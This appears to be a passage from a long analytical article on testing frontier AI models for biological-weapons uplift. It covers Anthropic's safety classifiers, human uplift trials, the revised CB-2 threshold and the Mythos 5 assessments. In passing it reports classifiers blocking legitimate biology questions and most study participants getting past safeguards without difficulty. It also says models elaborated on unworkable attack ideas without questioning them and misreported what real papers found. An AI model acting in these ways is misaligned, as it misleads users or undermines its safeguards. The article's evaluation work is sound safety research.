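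The safeguards already hinder some legitimate users. Before the launch, Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked the question or the answer for 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, and counted this as evidence of good coverage. But SecureBio had left some clearly hazardous information out of the test, so a working virologist might reasonably ask many of those questions. In a separate experiment, Anthropic quickly retrained a classifier to resist new attacks, and the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless biology would probably reduce such errors. Exemptions also help, though a large company can probably pass a check on its legitimacy and security more easily than an independent researcher.

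The other main objection is that Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the trial, chose the 2.8 threshold and judged whether its safeguards were sufficient. Perrigo pointed out that such policies were voluntary and that a company that broke them faced no outside penalty except damage to its reputation. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also changed its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Around the same time, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises.

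Anthropic replies that its policy gives it a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, since it would otherwise have to delay a product, and that the policy encourages competitors to do the same. With Claude Opus 4, the company chose the more burdensome option even though its trial result fell below its own threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it reads doubtful evidence in its favour. It also published more than most developers. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it assessed.

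Since then the company has made ASL-3 the default for any model about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable. It now reserves the acquisition trial for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2, and it did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. This saves money and errs on the side of caution, but leaves open whether the models protected under ASL-3 meet the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic still said only that they "potentially" did.

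Self-assessment has proved less reliable for the safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible", but it had not considered the contractor platforms. In August, according to The Next Web, it revised the February rating to "low" and said that other gaps of the same kind were more likely than it had thought. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports since April 2026, but it did not request one for the August report.

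## Trials with novices at the laboratory bench and at the computer

The RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic trials scored what people wrote. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research non-profit Active Site, had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks to test whether AI also helps with the practical work. In a separate study, researchers mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Both studies used models of the same generation. AI made novices far more accurate on the computer problems, but few people completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, and about the same number did so with AI as without it.

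### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many of them knew some theory. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

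The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August. Participants worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that together modelled viral reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered success at all three core tasks as their main outcome. They gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but participants had to find a procedure themselves, learn to use the equipment and pick the right supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

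The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters can't explain the results the way refusals might explain RAND's. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the statistician assigned the groups. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. Neither group could email anyone or post questions on forums.

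Two coordinators who had no part in the analysis collected the samples from both groups and shuffled them, so the staff who tested them did not know who had used AI. The tests were mostly instrument readings with a fixed pass mark, which left little room for generous marking. The researchers lowered one pass mark after the trial ended, but they did not yet know who was in which group.

### Four successes against five

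| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.76). There were only nine successes in the whole comparison, too few to conclude that AI made no difference.

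The uncertainty in a ratio of two low success rates depends mainly on how many people succeeded, and only slightly on how many took part. The usual approximation works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Nearly all of this comes from 1/4 and 1/5, the terms for the four and five successes. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 3.6 gives a range from 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more accurate method and obtained 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or having raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

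Three more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.38. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would have run from about 0.53 to 1.18, which would have ruled out any large benefit.

When the researchers chose the size of the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, many more than did. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, they would have needed about 250 people in each group.

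### Smaller gains along the way

Cell culture, in which participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, showed the clearest sign of a benefit. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, a gap that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gap was significant (p = 0.025). But participants chose whether to keep attending, so these smaller groups were no longer purely random. The researchers also tested several tasks, which makes one significant result less surprising.

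According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group did slightly better at three of the other four tasks. It did slightly worse at the fourth (16% against 18%), which required people to analyse DNA sequences on a computer before starting at the bench.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. Its best estimate was that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence. The researchers turned to this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome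 they had registered in advance.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task also misses every later step, so an early lead carries forward. A statistical model designed for ordered steps put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Part of the benefit was that more people in the AI group started the tasks at all.

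The effect of such partial progress on an attack is unclear. Someone with a year to work might turn an early lead into success, or might get stuck at the same late step as everyone else. Conditions in the trial were easier than real ones in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and ready supplies and did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. They were harder in other ways, because a real attacker could ask other people for help, study between sessions and take longer than eight weeks.

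### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before anyone knew them. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest to the actual results, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but there were so few of them that the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

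The results contradict these forecasts more clearly on the ability of novices than on the relative effect of AI. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with an underlying success rate of up to about 13%, which rules out the forecast of 27%. But the forecast increase from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval, since that extends to 2.62. The virologists, whose forecasts were the least accurate overall, expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, close to the 42% that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. Their main mistake was to think that almost one in three novices would succeed with the internet alone.

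Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. It makes sense that their estimate rose less than fivefold, because it covers accidents as well as attacks, and an attack takes more than laboratory skill.

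### A pilot at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model finished at the first attempt, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, at least three of those four successes would still fall in the AI group by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had finished. The paper reports three of five for the other group, though the attempts it describes add up to two.

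Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. The researchers doubt that formal significance tests suit this kind of study, and recommend recording in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model. In preparatory sessions, for example, they found that a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model largely avoided this problem, but people said its long answers slowed them down.

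### The same generation of models at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those using AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

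Novices with AI were right just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without, or roughly three and a half times as often. Their odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), at about one right answer for every five wrong ones, compared with about one for every 19. Novices with AI were still wrong most of the time because the questions were very hard.

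On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, above the experts' 31.0%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but on the fourth, in molecular biology, they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these comparisons don't show that a novice with a chatbot is as capable as a specialist with the same chatbot and more time.

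Novices would often have scored higher if they had submitted the model's answer. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. That advantage is doubtful because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online.

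In one long virology task, AI made no clear difference. Participants scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given all of them the research paper the task was based on, and suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's help elsewhere may have come from finding the right source.

In the same study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse, but participants who did not mention a difficulty may still have had one. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with its new classifiers, so the study offers little evidence about such protections.

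### Why the results differ

The difference between the two studies is unlikely to be due to chance. As an odds ratio, the laboratory result for the core tasks is 0.78, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 3.0, which barely overlaps with the computer study's interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The choice of models can't explain much of the difference either, because the leading models in the two studies were largely the same. Anthropic's trial of written plans, in which people with AI did much better, also used Claude Opus 4.

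The most familiar explanation is tacit knowledge, such as how to handle delicate samples or recognise healthy cells. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work.

But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation very well. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which experts had thought would be hard for novices because people normally learn it from a mentor. AI also seemed to help most with that task. The AI group had no advantage in the task that began with analysis on a computer, where a language model might have seemed most useful.

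A later study by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), suggests why. It examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the same task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before they began at the bench. The original analysis had credited 56 of the 60 people who requested materials with choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By their final attempt, only 29 people had a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Poor bench skills had looked like the main obstacle because only 12 of the 56 succeeded.

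Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 succeeded, or 41%, which is a much less discouraging figure for beginners. The other 31 could not have succeeded on their final attempt, however skilled they were. The 41% may overestimate bench skill, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. The models' mistakes help explain why AI gave no advantage on a problem it might have solved, but they don't show that AI made people worse at the task, since the internet-only group succeeded about as often.

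Novices find it hard to notice such mistakes. In the computer study, people with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident people without AI. A wrong answer that loses a mark in a test can waste days at the bench, and the beginner may not know afterwards whether the plan was wrong or they carried it out badly.

The novices may also have used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a sample or a machine. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped. Over the weeks, people in the AI group came to see the models as less useful, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

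Checking the model's answers doesn't always help, because someone who can't judge an answer may replace a right one with a wrong one. Most of the novices in the computer study tried to check, yet deferring more to the models was associated with better scores. In the laboratory, however, deferring could mean following bad advice about materials. How much a novice should defer depends on how often the model is right about the problem at hand, which the novice is unlikely to know.

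Benchmarks leave out much of this difficulty because their questions already describe the problem clearly. Some newer tests come closer to real work. In *LabBench* (not the older LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratories' records and asked AI agents to choose the next step, without pointing out which evidence mattered. The best two of the five agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. Agents earned marks for agreeing with what the laboratory decided, although a different experiment might sometimes have been just as sensible.

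OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026 for a similar reason. Older tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may be clearer than what people see in everyday laboratory work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that AI also helps professional scientists less in the laboratory than in the rest of their work.

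### Whether newer models would change the result

The models in both studies are more than a year old. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, according to a co-author's account published by METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI. Participants could use GPT-5 for only the last two weeks of the trial.

The transcripts give a specific reason to expect a larger effect now. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This calculation is optimistic, for the same reason that the 41% may be too high, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. But it suggests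 that better advice could raise the success rate considerably even if novices' manual skills were no better.

The forecasters expected much less change. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They had not seen the transcript analysis. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have tended to improve faster than most forecasters expected.

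Only another trial with people can settle the question, and trials are slow. Active Site's trial required the full attention of four people for more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year, each with several models, to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are still a good guide. In this account, the shortage of people who know how to run a trial is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

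A six-month wait may be tolerable when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but it is much harder to accept for a model that people have already downloaded. The co-author also argues that developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows the need for them, because effective classifiers take months to build.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think these studies tested the wrong people. Trained biologists can probably benefit from a model's knowledge before beginners can, so if regulators wait until novices succeed in trials, models may already have been helping more capable people for some time. Past attackers have also included people with scientific training, such as some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

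The argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If only the 30,000 or so people in Peppin and colleagues' estimate have the skills and access needed for a biological attack, and the wish to carry one out is as common among them as among everyone else, would-be attackers who lack the skills or access outnumber those who have both by more than 250,000 to one. Novices could then pose the greater overall risk, even if each had only a tiny chance of success and each expert had a much better one. The argument fails if a novice's chance of completing a whole attack is practically zero. The trial can't establish whether it is, because no participant had to complete a whole project.

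Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and differ more from one another than beginners do. According to METR, success is also harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Researchers can address the differences between experts by giving each person matched tasks with and without AI and comparing that person's two sets of results. OpenAI's 2024 study and later trials at Anthropic included trained biologists but assessed written work.

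The most important gap in the evidence may concern people with some training. The agents in the LabBench study chose better when given a one-sentence hint, and a person with a little laboratory experience might supply such a hint when a novice could not. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI, but they could check this only for cell culture, and none of their participants had spent more than two weeks practising the techniques.

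## Whether Claude Mythos 5 can replace expert biologists

By 2026, Anthropic already applied the safeguards for CB-1 (help with known weapons) to its strongest models by default, so another trial with beginners could hardly have changed how it protected them. The open question was whether the models had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. CB-2 concerns groups that already have money, laboratories and trained staff, and that may lack only one of the few specialists in the world who could take them further. Anthropic's human tests therefore came to involve mainly people with doctorates, often working in teams.

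Anthropic had also changed how it used test results. Its earlier policy required it to decide which AI Safety Level each model needed, so tests served mainly to rule a threshold in or out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first it published after rewriting the policy in February, explains that the company must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but now gives more weight to an overall estimate of risk that takes safeguards into account. Yes-or-no answers were also becoming harder to give, because Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the tests with objective scores. Anthropic therefore relied more on trends and on users' impressions, and it called those impressions "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

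### Biologists working with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its skill at cyberattacks, but the company still tested the model's biological abilities. In one trial, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

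The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

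A single failure is enough to ruin a protocol, so one with fewer failures may still not work. As a rough illustration, suppose that the 18 checks are independent and equally likely to go wrong. A protocol then has about a 0.03% chance of passing them all if the average is 6.6 failures, 0.7% if it is 4.3, and 15% if it is 1.8. On these assumptions, people with Mythos Preview were 27 times as likely to write a sound protocol as people with Opus 4.6, but their chance was still below 1%. The exact percentages mean little, because real mistakes tend to come together and a team could repair a faulty draft, but they show why a large improvement in the average can leave almost every protocol unusable. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult even for experts.

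Anthropic also ran the model five times as an agent, with additional tools and no human partner. Those runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone. Novices in the computer study in the previous section often did worse than the models they were using, and people with doctorates can apparently have the same problem.

In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help. Outside experts found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. They noticed that the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

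More than a dozen specialists also tested the model as red teamers. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. The median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it 3, for help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it 4. Anthropic's rule was to treat CB-2 capability as plausible if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the top rating.

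### A new definition of CB-2

In April 2026, CB-2 still covered any model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already included Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made people more productive in general. It had meant greater help, comparable to having a world-leading expert always available, and said it would probably change the wording.

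Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published its assessment of Mythos 5. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could get from design to use without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this change raises the threshold, although Anthropic had presented it as a clarification. Another post there, *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to reach and objects that it treats a shortage of top specialists as the only obstacle that counts. Mowshowitz considers the shortage a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

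In practice, the new definition mostly makes the threshold harder to reach, because a model can greatly help an expert team without replacing any of its experts. But the new threshold is not quite "strictly" harder. The old definition required damage far beyond that of Covid-19, and the new one requires only the potential for catastrophic harm, so a model that could replace the specialist needed for a weapon about as deadly as Covid would meet the new definition but not the old one.

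Anthropic had a fair reason to revise the threshold, since one that many models had arguably crossed could not guide decisions about the next model. It could have specified how much help counts as significant, for example by how much the help reduces the time or staff a project needs. Instead, it chose to ask whether a model can replace experts, so a model no longer crosses the threshold just by greatly speeding up an expert team.

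### Teams with and without specialists

In June 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. They are the same model with different safeguards. According to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), red teamers found Mythos 5 stronger than Mythos Preview. Two biologists rated it at least as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and several experts said it had done work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant. Chemists rated it higher than the median biologist did.

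Anthropic then gave the model to five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of planning a catastrophic attack. All five settled on the same broad approach, and every plan had critical gaps. The evidence for uplift is weak because the participants judged it themselves and Anthropic describes no comparison teams without the model. A parallel chemistry trial compared seven chemists using the model with a tiny control group of three using only the internet. It found significant uplift, but the plans still depended on untested physical assumptions.

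The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the designs, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. This suggested to Anthropic that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

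Six teams are too few to establish that. If luck alone decided the ranking, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation, but it would also be unsurprising if specialists had a modest advantage and one or two of them did worse than usual.

The exercise also had no teams working without the model, the comparison that matters most for CB-2. Nobody knows how far ahead of the generalists the specialists would have been if neither had used it. If they would have been well ahead, the result is more worrying than it first appears. A model can replace a specialist if it brings a generalist up to the level of a specialist working without AI, and these generalists kept up with specialists who had the same model. But if the task depended little on specialist knowledge, the exercise provides almost no evidence about whether the model can replace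 experts.

The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by this estimate the teams finished about 36 times as fast with AI. No team did the work without AI to check the estimate, and Anthropic could not test whether the designs would succeed. The figure is therefore best read as the graders' opinion of how much reading, planning and writing the model saved.

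### Scores on automated tests

The automated tests need no human participants, and Anthropic has set a level for each that it considers notable.

| Test | Notable level | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Sequence design | 75th percentile of people | Exceeded | Exceeded | Exceeded |
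| Sequence prediction | 75th percentile of people | Exceeded; also above the 90th | Exceeded; also above the 90th | Exceeded; also above the 90th |

The virology tasks concern known weapons, so they relate to CB-1. Scores on them have stopped rising, and Anthropic attributes the score of 0.77 to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn marks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, still far above the experts. Anthropic plans to drop another test, on evading the screening of DNA orders, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. Mythos 5 met the criteria for two of ten targets, and its successor met them for one.

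The sequence tests are more relevant to novel weapons. They come from Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Since 2018 it has given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. From a small set of measurements, they had to predict how well other biological sequences would perform and design better ones. Mythos 5 made eight attempts. On average, it scored above the 75th percentile of the human participants for design and above the 90th for prediction, and one attempt produced a better design than any of theirs.

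People had at most two or three hours, and the models had a two-hour limit on tool use. These limits make the comparison roughly even, but an attacker could leave a model running for days. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 24 hours and eight earlier attempts to learn from, it improved on every measure except overall prediction. The standard scores therefore probably understate what the model could do in a longer project.

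In another of Dyno's tests, models could train on data that was easy to misapply. Earlier models did worse with the data than without it, while Mythos 5 remained accurate. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

### Why Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short

People who worked with Mythos 5 had a lower opinion of its judgement. They found that it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that it often noticed a scientific flaw in a request and carried on anyway. Its first plans were so optimistic that reviewers repeatedly made it revise or withdraw them. It was good at recombining published work but rarely came up with anything reviewers considered new.

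Anthropic's main reasons for concluding that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold were that the model was weak at generating ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It also discounted the high test scores, because AI generally does better on well-defined tests than in real work, and because getting the best scientific results from a model still takes expertise. It called its conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In the same document, it said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, and that it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

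These statements are compatible under the new definition. To use invented figures, the model might raise an expert team's chance of developing a novel weapon from 10% to 20%, while a team without a top specialist has almost no chance with or without it. The model would then have doubled the danger from expert teams without replacing any experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's August risk report took the same position on its models in general, concluding that they may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the revised threshold. Under the April wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to say that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold.

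Some of the model's weaknesses would matter less to a well-resourced team than to a novice, because competent biologists can challenge an optimistic plan and supply some of the judgement the model lacks. However, the red teamers found that Mythos 5 recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. A team might therefore need someone who knew the right answer and could not rely only on spotting mistakes, which supports Anthropic's conclusion.

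The company didn't rely on that conclusion alone, and gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology, which it had not thought necessary for earlier public models. But classifiers can't stop someone who steals the model's parameters and runs them elsewhere. Anthropic said that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt might have a significant chance of getting unrestricted access, though Anthropic did not believe that such states were making this a priority. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models and very uncertain.

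### The evidence on Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic decided that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed CB-2 either. Biologists gave it a median rating of 2, and those who had tested both versions rated it no higher than Mythos 5. Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a novel or enhanced agent with its help and produced plans that were only marginally feasible. The model almost never invented citations, which was an improvement, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, and only someone who knew the field was likely to notice. It also presented guesses as firm estimates and proposed work that did not fit the available staff and laboratory space.

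Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams, two of which included specialists. This time the specialist teams did slightly better, partly because they noticed technical details that the model had missed. But the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The two exercises suggest that specialists have at most a small advantage when everyone has the model, at least in planning defensive work.

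On the public evidence, Anthropic is probably right that Claude Mythos 5 cannot replace expert biologists. The best reason to think so is that the model makes mistakes that only an expert is likely to catch, so a team using it would still need a specialist to check its work.

Despite the long list of tests, the case against CB-2 depends on the opinions of a small number of people, because the automated scores are mostly at or above Anthropic's notable levels. These people don't always agree. Of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it 3 and the third gave it 0. Under the rule Anthropic used in April, a panel of three could have indicated CB-2 capability only if all of them had given the top rating.

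The testers also generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which occasionally refused harmful tasks or underperformed on them. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the final model's. If so, the human tests were biased towards finding that the model fell short, which Anthropic says modestly lowers its confidence.

Outsiders played a larger part in assessing other risks. METR spent ten working days testing the model's ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic published METR's conclusions. In biology, Dyno supplied the sequence tests and Frontier Design Group worked on the crop exercise, but Anthropic published no independent view on whether the model had crossed CB-2. An outside assessor would be especially useful here because the judgment depends so much on how Anthropic interprets the experts' comments.

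A better trial would have specialists and generalists do the same task, with and without the model. If generalists with the model matched specialists without it, and generalists without it did much worse, that would be direct evidence that the model can substitute for specialists. Such a trial would be expensive. Ten teams in each of the four groups would mean 40 teams, eight times as many as took part in the September exercise, and there are few world-leading specialists. The matched-task design mentioned earlier for trials with experts would reduce the number of teams needed.

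### Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos-class model, scored 82.6% without its safeguards. The ability to design proteins is therefore no longer confined to the models that Anthropic restricts most tightly. A higher score on such a test barely affects the earlier reasons against CB-2, because the test sets the goal for the model. Someone developing a novel weapon would also have to choose a promising goal and recognise when a plan was failing.

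OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears close to Anthropic's models in general scientific ability. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 68.1% for Astra. Astra and Opus 5.5 performed about equally well in the LabBench study. Neither test measures help with weapons, but the results give no reason to think that only Anthropic's models might replace experts.

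OpenAI's Critical threshold differs from Anthropic's current one, however, because a model can reach it even if the expert it helps remains indispensable. In this respect it is closer to Anthropic's definition of CB-2 before May 2026. If both companies found that their models greatly helped expert teams but could not replace the experts, OpenAI might have to report that its model had crossed a threshold, while Anthropic would not.

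## Filtering, trusted access and government suspension of Claude Fable 5

Because Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, Anthropic released the public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry on 9 June 2026. It offered Mythos 5, with the cyber filters lifted, at the same price to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions triggered no filters, and that in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

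Researchers soon complained that the filters blocked too much. The US government worried that they blocked too little, and three days after the launch it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw both forms worldwide.

### How a classifier is built

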